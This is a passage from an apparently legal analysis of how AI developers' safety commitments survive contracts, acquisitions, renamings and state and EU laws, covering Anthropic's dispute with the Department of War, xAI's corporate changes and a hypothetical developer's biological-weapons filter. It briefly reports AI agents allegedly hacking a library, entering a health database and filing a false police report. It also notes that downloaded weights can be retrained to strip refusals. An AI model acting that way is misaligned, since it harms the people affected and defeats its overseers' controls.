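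The department objected to a supplier having a veto over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of the bans. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the usage policy. Still, if only Anthropic can grant an exception, its staff would have to decide whether to grant one during an emergency, and the department had some reason to dislike that. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, gave the government's view in an April post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

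Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes the related argument that a business customer that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say over it, while developers keep strong authority over whether a model is safe to release. The paper also promotes a system Wang had already proposed for approving and recording AI actions, so its comparison is not disinterested. The argument fits a company risking its own money better than it fits surveillance, where much of the harm would fall on the people being watched.

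Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal notice in March covered Anthropic "and its subsidiaries and affiliates", a phrase that does not appear in any of the three joint safety pledges.

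Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also held that the statute at issue there, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic. But the judge said the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling does not require the department to accept any supplier's usage policy.

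The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the supplier need not have a malicious motive. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

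The two courts gave different weight to similar facts. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on one episode in which Claude turned down questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic said a potential operation would violate its terms. In the California order's account of what appear to be the same episodes, the agency was using commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

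According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The argument about updates seems weak, since the department tests each replacement before using it. The argument about training is stronger, because a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse them during an operation even if the contract permits them.

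On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

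Mondaq reads the decision to mean that ordinary safety training and contractual restrictions can count as manipulation if they might disrupt something the government needs. On that reading, a developer that insists on a flow-down clause could lose both the contract and its place in other companies' defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. If Anthropic had instead agreed to "all lawful uses", its two bans would no longer have bound the department, and continuing to claim that they did would have misled the public.

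The surviving designation also has its own flow-down rule, which runs from the customer to its suppliers. Federal procurement clauses bar contractors from providing or using a prohibited supplier's products "as part of the performance of the contract", including products their subcontractors use. Before submitting the required declaration, a bidder must make a reasonable inquiry into what it and its suppliers use.

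Mondaq advises that contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, and that unrelated parts of their business may be able to keep using Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) is more cautious and tells defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement. The department can extend its terms to distant subcontractors more easily than Anthropic can, because every company in the chain wants the department's money.

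### Open weights

Developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download can still impose conditions through the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, for example, includes an acceptable use policy and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on a copy of the agreement. Other developers use general software licences, such as the MIT licence, that do not restrict how people use the model.

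A developer can enforce its conditions mainly by suing for breach of contract, if the user accepted the licence, or for copyright infringement, if permission to copy the model depended on obeying the condition. A federal appeals court accepted the copyright approach for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). That approach is less certain to work for model weights, because copyright generally protects human authorship and an automated training process sets their values. If copyright does not apply, someone who got a copy from a third party without accepting the licence might have no obligation to the developer.

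Even a clearly enforceable licence would not restore the developer's technical control. A person who downloads M can run it without the separate filter program and retrain it to remove many of the refusals Lab trained into it. Lab could end that person's licence and demand that they delete the weights, but it could not reliably find all the copies or check that anyone had deleted them. Anthropic at least knows which organisations run Claude Gov and can decline to supply the next version to one of them. Once Lab has published its weights, it may not know who its licensees are, and it can withhold its next model from one of them only by withholding it from the public.

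Suppose Lab published M's weights under a licence that required every user to keep the biological weapons filter on. Anyone who accepted the licence and then removed the filter would be in breach of it. But Lab had promised never to deploy M without the filter, and California's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. On the strict reading, Lab would break its promise as soon as someone ran M without the filter, and arguably as soon as it published the weights. If Lab had promised only to take reasonable steps, a court would have to decide whether Lab could reasonably rely on a licence condition that it could not enforce against most of the people who might ignore it.

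## What happens to a commitment when a company, a team or a model is sold

The contracts between Lab, Host and Platform are all written on the assumption that Lab still exists and owns M, which may not be true after a sale. Suppose a company called Buyer wants Lab's business. It could buy Lab's shares, merge with Lab, buy Lab's assets, or license Lab's models and hire its staff. Users might hardly notice which of these Buyer chose, but the choice largely determines which company holds Lab's old obligations.

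### Four ways to buy an AI business

In a share purchase, Buyer pays Parent and the other shareholders for their stakes. Lab remains the same legal person, so it keeps its contracts, its debts and its promise about the filter. Buyer does not take on any of these just by owning the shares, and neither did Parent. The main danger to the promise is that Buyer can appoint new directors, who can rewrite Lab's safety framework.

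When two companies merge, the survivor takes over what the other owned and owed, so if Lab merged into Buyer, Buyer would owe whatever Lab had owed. Many buyers avoid this by setting up a subsidiary and merging the target with it, which lawyers call a triangular merger. Only the merged subsidiary then owes what the target owed, and the buyer is just its shareholder.

In an asset purchase, Buyer chooses what to take. It might buy M's weights, the copyrights and the brand name, and leave Lab with its debts and lawsuits. Under the general American rule, obligations stay with the seller unless the buyer agrees to take them on. If Lab then pays out the purchase price to its shareholders and dissolves, people with claims against it may have nobody left to sue.

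Buyer could also license Lab's models and offer jobs to Lab's staff. Lab would keep its name, its weights and all its obligations, but might have almost nobody left to meet those obligations. Lab's commitments would not become Buyer's just because employees moved there, even if one of them was the chief executive who signed the commitment about the filter.

### When an asset buyer takes on the seller's obligations

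Successor liability rules determine when a buyer takes on a seller's obligations. By default an asset buyer does not, but courts commonly recognise four exceptions. The simplest is assumption, where Buyer agrees to take on an obligation. Purchase agreements usually list the liabilities the buyer accepts. A court can also infer assumption from conduct, for instance if Buyer told Lab's customers that it would honour their contracts.

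A de facto merger is an asset purchase with the same practical effect as a merger. Courts consider whether the seller's owners became owners of the buyer, whether the seller soon dissolved, whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business running, and whether the managers, staff and premises stayed the same. Many courts require continuity of ownership, so the exception is much more likely to apply if Buyer paid for Lab's assets with its own shares than with cash.

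Mere continuation is narrower and applies when the buyer is essentially the seller under another name, with the same owners and directors. This exception prevents a company from avoiding its debts by selling its business to such a buyer. The fraud exception applies when the parties arrange a sale to escape the seller's obligations. If a hospital sued Lab over a missing filter and Lab then sold M to another of Parent's subsidiaries for $1, a court could let the hospital collect from that subsidiary.

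California has a further exception for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man was hurt when he fell from a ladder. Its manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved, and the buyer had kept making the same ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had left the man without a remedy against the manufacturer and partly because the buyer was profiting from the manufacturer's reputation. Many other states reject this exception. Because the exception covers injuries but not broken promises, it would help someone whom M harmed more than someone whose only complaint was that the filter was missing.

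Like veil piercing, these rules cover only obligations the law already recognises. Buyer could inherit a contractual duty to give the hospital a filter, but it could hardly inherit a voluntary pledge. Buyer can still bind itself by repeating the pledge. If it left Lab's framework on its website and sold M under Lab's name, consumers could reasonably take the promise to be Buyer's own, and the FTC could treat it that way.

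### Novation and promises that the maker can revise

Novation replaces one party to a contract with another. Lab, Buyer and the hospital would all have to agree, and Buyer would then take over Lab's obligation to provide the filter. Without the hospital's consent, Lab would remain responsible even if Buyer provided the filter. The hospital might refuse to release Lab if Buyer had a worse safety record, or ask for a guarantee in return for the release.

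The US government has long used novation when a contractor sells the assets it needs to perform a federal contract. In the standard agreement, the buyer assumes the contractor's obligations, the government accepts the buyer, and the seller guarantees the buyer's performance. Novation is ordinarily unnecessary when the contractor's shares are sold, because the contracting party has not changed.

A promise to the public cannot be transferred by novation, because nobody can release the developer from it, but an undertaking to a regulator could be. For example, California's Attorney General could agree to accept another entity in place of the OpenAI Foundation.

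A promise can pass to a buyer intact and still protect very little. If Lab could revise its framework whenever it liked, Buyer would acquire that power too and could weaken the promise. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the promisor free to do as it pleases, and courts do not enforce such promises. A company can avoid this problem by agreeing to give reasonable notice of changes, but the other side then gets little more than the notice itself.

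Safety frameworks often leave the developer free to change its commitments. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) described measures it "may utilize" and said it planned to "continuously review and adjust" the document. xAI repeated the sentence about adjustment in its December 2025 framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. A new owner can usually make the same changes as the old one, but it must publish its reasons, as SB 53 requires.

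### What the FTC told Facebook and WhatsApp

Before Facebook completed its 2014 purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies. Rich (2014) noted that they made different privacy promises, and the law firm Hunton quotes her as writing that WhatsApp's went further than Facebook's. Facebook therefore had an obvious reason to replace WhatsApp's promises with its own.

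Rich warned that "regardless of the acquisition, WhatsApp must continue to honor these promises", according to the FTC. If WhatsApp did not, both companies could be violating the law on deceptive practices. WhatsApp had made the promises, and both companies had told consumers that it would keep its current practices after any sale.

Rich wrote in the letter that the companies needed users' affirmative consent before making a material change to how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data collected in future, Rich only recommended letting users opt out of any change. People who had handed over their data under the old promise therefore received more protection than people who joined later and could read the new terms.

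This distinction suits some AI commitments better than others. If Lab had promised never to train models on users' conversations, Buyer should need those users' consent before training on conversations from before the sale. The promise about the biological weapons filter mostly protects people who gave Lab nothing and may never have heard of it. Buyer could argue that it was free to drop the filter after announcing the change publicly, at least for customers without a contract that required the filter.

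Rich's letter was an official's warning, not a ruling, and she wrote only that the companies "could be" in violation. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share some account information with Facebook and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of certain uses. Privacy groups complained that this fell short of the consent she had described, but the FTC is not known to have brought a case over the change.

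A consent order, which a company accepts to settle a case, gives the FTC a firmer basis for pursuing a later owner of the business. The FTC's 2012 consent order over Facebook's privacy promises defined the respondent as Facebook, Inc., "its successors and assigns". That wording is evidence that the order was meant to outlast a reorganisation, but it does not bind every buyer. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), which concerned similar wording in a labour board's order, the US Supreme Court said that whether a successor was bound depended on the facts, including whether the sale was a way to evade the order.

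Twitter agreed to an FTC order in 2022 and merged into a new company, X Corp., the following year. X Corp. asked a federal judge to end or change the order, and the judge refused. The voluntary AI pledges do not mention successors or assigns, and no court supervises them.

### Hiring the team: Inflection and Character.AI

Inflection was one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired most of its roughly 70 staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for the licence.

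Inflection stayed in business, and its commitments stayed with it. Two months after most of its staff had left, it was one of 16 organisations that joined the Seoul pledge. The pledge called for a published safety framework, but METR's list has none from Inflection.

Microsoft did not inherit Inflection's promises, but it had joined both pledges itself, so its own commitments covered any model it developed with the new team. If Microsoft had made no pledges, the promises would have applied only to Inflection, which had lost most of the people able to keep them, and the people who moved to Microsoft would have worked under no pledge.

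The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under competition law, but cleared it. That decision does not make Microsoft liable for Inflection's obligations. A claimant arguing that the deal was a de facto merger would have to explain why Inflection was still trading and why its shareholders had not received Microsoft shares.

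A company that hires a developer's staff can acquire their knowledge, even though it does not take on the developer's promises. Under the Restatement of Agency, a company generally counts as knowing any fact its employees know that matters to their work, even if they learned it in a previous job, unless they must keep it secret for someone else. Suppose Lab's engineers discovered that M could help design a pathogen and then moved to Buyer, which had a licence for M. Buyer would not break Lab's promise by releasing M without the filter, but it would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

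Google's deal with Character.AI had a similar structure. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on chatbots at Google before founding Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men. Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots heavily.

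Garcia's son died in February 2024, six months before Google's deal with Character.AI, so her claims against Google had to concern its earlier conduct. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. The judge held that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google supplied a component of a defective product by helping to build its models into Character.AI's service. The judge also held that she had adequately alleged that Google knew of the danger and assisted the company, partly by providing computing power.

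At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Both grounds concerned Google's own conduct, as with the parent company in *Bestfoods*, and neither treated Google as Character.AI's successor.

### xAI's changes of purpose, owner and name

xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It dropped that status in May 2024, the month it joined the Seoul pledge, but still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. No buyer was involved. xAI ended the commitment by amending its own charter,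 so there was nothing left for a later owner to inherit.

Fortune (2026) reported that xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion. By then "xAI" could refer to more than one company. In an August 2025 complaint against a former engineer, xAI defined the name as X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC together. Ex Populus, a company suing over a trademark, named the same two businesses, a Nevada corporation and a Nevada limited liability company.

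SpaceX's purchase involved another company, X.AI Holdings Corp. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), a SpaceX subsidiary first merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. Shareholders of X.AI Holdings Corp. received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their shares, unless they were entitled to cash and chose it. Newser (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Nevada filings show the deal closed on 2 February 2026.

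Nevada law gives the surviving entity the liabilities of the companies that merged, so X.AI Holdings LLC took over whatever the old holding company owed. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC were not parties to the merger agreement. If they were subsidiaries of the holding company, as its name suggests, the purchase changed their ultimate owner but not their obligations. SpaceX expressly assumed xAI employees' stock options, which became options on SpaceX shares, but none of the agreement's nine articles is about safety commitments.

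xAI was then renamed twice. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported the first rebranding in July, after Musk said that xAI would no longer be a separate company under SpaceX. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* reported that the business became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

The contracting party was still a separate company after the brand changed. In April, xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) were an agreement with X.AI LLC, a Nevada company. By 27 October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) were an agreement with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, also a Nevada company. The contracting party for business customers changed in the same way between xAI's May terms and SpaceXSI's October terms.

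The most likely explanation is that X.AI LLC and X.AI Corp. were renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. A company that changes its name is still the same legal person and keeps all its obligations. If SpaceX instead moved the business to new companies, the rules on mergers or asset purchases would apply. The table is based on the assumption that the companies were renamed.

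| Commitment | Name on it | Probable bound party today |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporation purpose, 2023 | xAI | Nobody, since it ended in May 2024 |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | xAI | SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. |
| EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | xAI | Whichever of the Corp. and the LLC signed |
| Safety framework, June 2026 | xAI | Whichever of the two develops Grok, or both |
| White House accord, September 2026 | xAI | One or both of the two, or SpaceX itself |
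| Customer terms, October 2026 | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | The same company |

The customer terms are the most precise about which company they bind, but they commit it to the least on safety. SpaceXSI reserves the right to modify the terms, provides its chatbot, Grok, "as is", and makes users responsible for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". The terms do not cover people who use Grok on X, who must accept X's terms instead.

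The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI would sign one of the code's three chapters. In September 2026, two months after the first rebranding, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still named the signatory as "xAI" and did not identify a legal entity.

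If the Corp. signed and the LLC provides Grok in Europe, the LLC could not safely rely on the signature. The LLC would still have its duties under the Act, because a provider that does not adhere to the code must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The group seems to regard the signature as continuing, since xAI (2026) used terms from the code's safety chapter in its June 2026 framework, months after the sale. SpaceXSI could remove most of the doubt by signing again under the provider's full legal name.

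### Suing the renamed companies

People suing over Grok have also had to choose among these entities. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety and that users had made sexual images of people without their consent. UA.News' *Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX over Grok AI* says that Virginia relies on an estimate of images generated between December 2025 and January 2026, before SpaceX bought xAI. If SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. is X.AI Corp. under a new name, the sale gives it no defence, because the alleged conduct was its own.

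Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which a former engineer's lawyers filed in June, names both X.AI Corp. and SpaceX as defendants. To win against SpaceX, the engineer will need to show more than that it owns xAI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued five AI groups on 12 November but left out SpaceX itself. Their complaint uses "SpaceX" as shorthand for the two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies. The nonprofits want a California court to bar the developers from building more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

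The nonprofits argue that the companies are using unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. They cite the executives' own warnings and incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian health database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that the companies did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

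The nonprofits seek an order about future conduct, so they need to sue whichever companies are developing the models now, and do not need to prove that either SpaceX company inherited a promise. A later transfer is therefore a greater risk to their case than an earlier one. If they won and SpaceX then moved Grok's development to a new subsidiary, then to enforce the order against the subsidiary they would have to show that it was a successor or was knowingly helping to evade the order.

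The complaint quotes Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". He made it nine years before xAI existed, so it cannot be an xAI commitment, but it may help to show what Musk, as the companies' leader, knew about the danger.

### Selling M's weights without Lab

Suppose Lab sells Buyer the weights of M and all of Lab's rights in the model for cash, deletes its copies and goes on to develop another model. Buyer then offers M to the public without the biological weapons filter. New York's AI law has provisions on the transfer of a model, but the general rules determine what happens to Lab's own promise.

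Lab remains bound, because selling M does not cancel its promise never to deploy M without the filter. Whether the sale breaks that promise depends again on what "deploy" means. SB 53's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, excludes making a model available to a third party primarily for developing or evaluating it. If "deploy" has the same meaning in Lab's promise, Lab would break the promise by handing over the weights without the filter when Buyer plans to sell M straight away. Lab would have a better defence if Buyer had bought M mainly to develop it further.

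If Lab supplied the filter and Buyer later removed it, Lab would be in breach on the strict reading of its promise and could no longer fix the problem. If Lab had promised only to take reasonable steps, it would mainly have to show that it had chosen Buyer carefully and required the filter in the sale contract.

Buyer is probably not bound by Lab's promise. It did not make the promise, and the usual exceptions that make a buyer responsible for a seller's obligations are unlikely to apply, because Buyer bought one asset for cash, Lab is still in business, and the two companies have different owners. Buyer could still be liable if it agreed to take on the promise, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape an obligation Lab already had. If M harmed someone, Buyer could also be liable for its own decision to remove the filter.

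The sale could also disrupt the contracts with Platform and Host. If Lab kept its licence agreement with Platform, it would have the right to require the filter but would no longer own the model. If Lab transferred the agreement to Buyer, Buyer could enforce the filter clause or waive it. Host would still have M's weights on its computers, so the parties would need to agree on who could tell Host to shut M down or delete its copy.

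Lab could deal with most of these problems in the sale contract:

> (1) Before receiving the weights, Buyer shall publicly promise, in its own name, never to make M available without the biological weapons filter. (2) Buyer shall not weaken that promise without the written consent of a named independent safety organisation, which may enforce this clause. (3) Buyer shall not transfer M to anyone who has not accepted the same terms.

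Paragraph (1) would make Buyer answerable for a statement of its own, so the FTC would not have to prove that Buyer was Lab's successor. Paragraph (2) would prevent Buyer from simply revising the promise, and would leave someone able to enforce it if Lab dissolved or lost interest. Under paragraph (3), a second buyer would have to accept the terms before receiving M. If Buyer sold M without that acceptance, the organisation could sue Buyer for breach but might have no claim against the company that now held the weights.

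## How AI laws choose the party they bind

The clauses in the sale contract for M would bind Buyer because Buyer agreed to them. A statute can bind a company that has made no agreement or promise, but legislators first have to define which company they mean. California and New York have chosen the company that trained the model, while the European Union (EU) has chosen the company that puts it on the European market. For M, these could be two different companies, and a third may have turned off the filter.

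### Training as the test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer". The definition that Counsel Stack reproduces covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or started training one, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) to do so. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

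New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The two laws differ slightly in scope, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. New York exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If Host's data centre were in New York, M would be operating there and the Act would apply. It would still bind Lab, because Host does not train a model by renting out computers.

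Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the penalties in both states apply only to them. In New York, the penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can seek them. Gluck also lists court orders among New York's remedies, but the penalty section of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows only monetary penalties. The Attorney General might still get an order under another law.

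### Parent's revenue and Lab's duty

A frontier developer is large if, "together with its affiliates", it had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Suppose Lab had revenues of $100 million and Parent had $450 million from its other businesses. Parent's 60% stake gives it control of Lab, so their combined revenues were $550 million and Lab is large. Without Parent, Lab would have only the basic reporting duties, and neither Act would penalise it for neglecting them.

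Parent's revenue makes Lab a large developer, but Parent is not itself a developer because it has trained nothing. It therefore does not have to publish a framework and faces no penalty if Lab departs from Lab's own. If Lab could not pay a $1 million penalty, the state could collect the money from Parent only through a general exception in company law, such as veil piercing.

News reports can leave out the affiliates. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes large developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exclude Lab.

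The sum also depends on whether Parent's $450 million already includes Lab's $100 million, as it would in the consolidated accounts that groups usually publish. If it did, the group would have earned $450 million in total and Lab would not be large, since "collectively" suggests counting each dollar once. Lab would also not be large if Parent held 27% of the shares and had no other means of control.

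A small developer can also become large when someone buys it. If a company with revenues of $1 billion bought Lab's shares in June, Lab might have to publish a framework immediately or not until the following year, because the definition refers to the previous year's revenue but does not specify whether to count the previous year's affiliates or the current ones.

### Possible routes to Parent

The state could argue that Parent "initiated the training" of M. The argument would be strongest if Parent had ordered Lab to build M, approved the design and paid for the computing. Approval by Parent's release committee would not be enough, because the committee approved the terms for supplying M to customers after Lab had trained it. For the same reason, the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release does not show that it started the training of any model.

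Even a Parent that ordered the training could reply that Lab, not Parent, used the computing power, which is the other half of the definition. It could also argue that "initiated" concerns timing and covers a developer whose training run has begun but not finished. The New York bill's history gives this reading some support, because the version introduced in the State Assembly had a separate rule for a person who "sets out to train" a frontier model, which applied before the training started. But this is only weak evidence of what the phrase means, because California's legislators wrote it and New York adopted it later.

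New York law supports a second argument, because its definition of "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". If Parent's engineers and Lab's engineers trained M together, on computers that Parent rented, the two companies could count as a single person that trained M. The group would then be the frontier developer and would owe the framework duty. SB 53's definitions do not include "person", so California's Attorney General would have to find support for this reading elsewhere.

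Acting in concert presumably requires more than belonging to the same group. If a parent and its subsidiaries always counted as one person, the legislature would have had little need to add affiliates' revenue to the developer's. New York's Act also has no rule for dividing a penalty among group members, so Parent could dispute its share.

New York's bill as introduced addressed this more directly. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, it would have made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured the group to avoid liability. New York's wording made clear that the structure also had to hinder recovering penalties or damages or obtaining a court order.

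The New York bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the Act to customers in return for access to its products. Lab could still have required Platform to keep the filter on, but could not have made Platform pay Lab's penalties. Neither clause was in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

### New York's repealed transfer clause

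The December 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered the sale of a model. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient was to "be considered the large developer" and had to meet the Act's requirements.

If Lab had sold M outright while that rule was in force, Buyer would have had to publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released M if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties from a biological weapon. The penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Lab's promise about the filter would not have passed to Buyer. Buyer could have written a different protocol, though one with no protection against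 biological weapons would have been difficult to defend.

It is debatable whether the clause covered a sale by a company like Lab. It came right after a sentence exempting universities doing academic research, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* treats the two as one rule that exempts universities only if they do not later transfer their rights to commercial entities. On this reading, the clause stopped companies from taking over a university's model without taking on any duties.

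The broader reading seems better, because the clause refers to a transfer by "a person", which the Act defined to include companies, and puts the duties on the recipient instead of removing the university's exemption. However, the clause's position gives some support to Mondaq's narrower reading.

Sellers and buyers could have avoided the clause fairly easily. If Lab had kept a right to use M in its own research, Buyer would not have received full rights and Lab would have remained the large developer. An exclusive licence would have had the same result, even if Buyer controlled every use of M. The clause also did not expressly release the seller. After a full transfer, Lab would still have been a company that had trained a frontier model, but the Act placed its main duties on "the large developer of such frontier model", which suggests that each model was to have only one large developer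 at a time.

New York's legislature repealed the transfer clause when it replaced the whole article with a text based on California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection concerned the bill as a whole, so the legislature may have dropped the clause simply because California's law had no equivalent.

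The first version may have been in force for about a week. Alston & Bird gave its effective date as 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment postponed the start to January 2027, and nobody is known to have relied on the clause in the meantime.

Without it, a sale can leave M outside the framework duty in both states. Buyer has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer. Lab remains one, but the framework it must publish and follow is for "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and M may no longer be Lab's. If that phrase means the models Lab trained, Lab must keep applying its framework to a model it can no longer access. If it means the models Lab owns, no company has the duty for M.

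The result is different if Buyer acquires Lab and not just M. After a share purchase, Lab's duties continue. After a merger, the surviving company is less certain to count as having trained M. A court would have good reason to treat it that way, though, because otherwise a developer could shed its duties by merging with an empty company.

### Telling New York who owns the developer

New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their ownership, which California does not. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They file the statement with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's costs.

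The statement must identify the developer and "all names under which" it does business. This could clear up some of the confusion that brand names cause. Whichever SpaceX company develops Grok, for example, would have to give its legal name and the names it trades under.

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold is 50% for publicly traded companies. Both rules seem to apply to a private developer whose ultimate parent is publicly traded, and the Act does not specify which prevails. Parent would be listed under either rule because it owns 60% of Lab. A cloud company that owned 27% of a developer, as Microsoft did of OpenAI in October 2025, would be listed only under the 5% rule.

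Being listed does not oblige an owner to follow the developer's framework. The list would mainly show an investigator who suspected that an owner had directed the developer's work whose records to request.

The developer must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model transfers, or after a material change in the information, whichever comes first, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. If Lab sold M, it would have to file again. The Act does not require the statement to name the buyer, but DIGIT can prescribe further information, which could include the buyer's name.

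It is less clear whether Buyer must file anything. The filing duty applies to large frontier developers, and Buyer is not one. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure "as required by this section". The Act does not define "large frontier model". DIGIT could argue that "any person" includes a company that bought M and now runs it. Buyer would answer that it is not missing a disclosure because the section does not require one from it, and this seems the more natural reading. DIGIT could clarify this in its regulations, but it would have a weak legal basis for imposing the framework duty on Buyer as well, because the legislature gave that duty to developers.

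New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against a company that did not register.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that the law adds independent audits of developers' compliance with safety requirements. An audit makes a breach easier to detect but does not by itself change who is in breach. If Illinois defines a developer as California does, its law would bind Lab but not Parent, Host or Platform.

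### Placing a model on the European market

The EU AI Act assigns its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity.

A company can meet this definition without training a model. If Parent had commissioned M from Lab and launched it in Europe as "Parent AI", Parent would be the provider there, but the California and New York laws would still bind Lab. If Lab had instead trained M and used it only for its own research, SB 53 would apply to Lab, but Lab would probably not be a provider in Europe because it had put nothing on the market.

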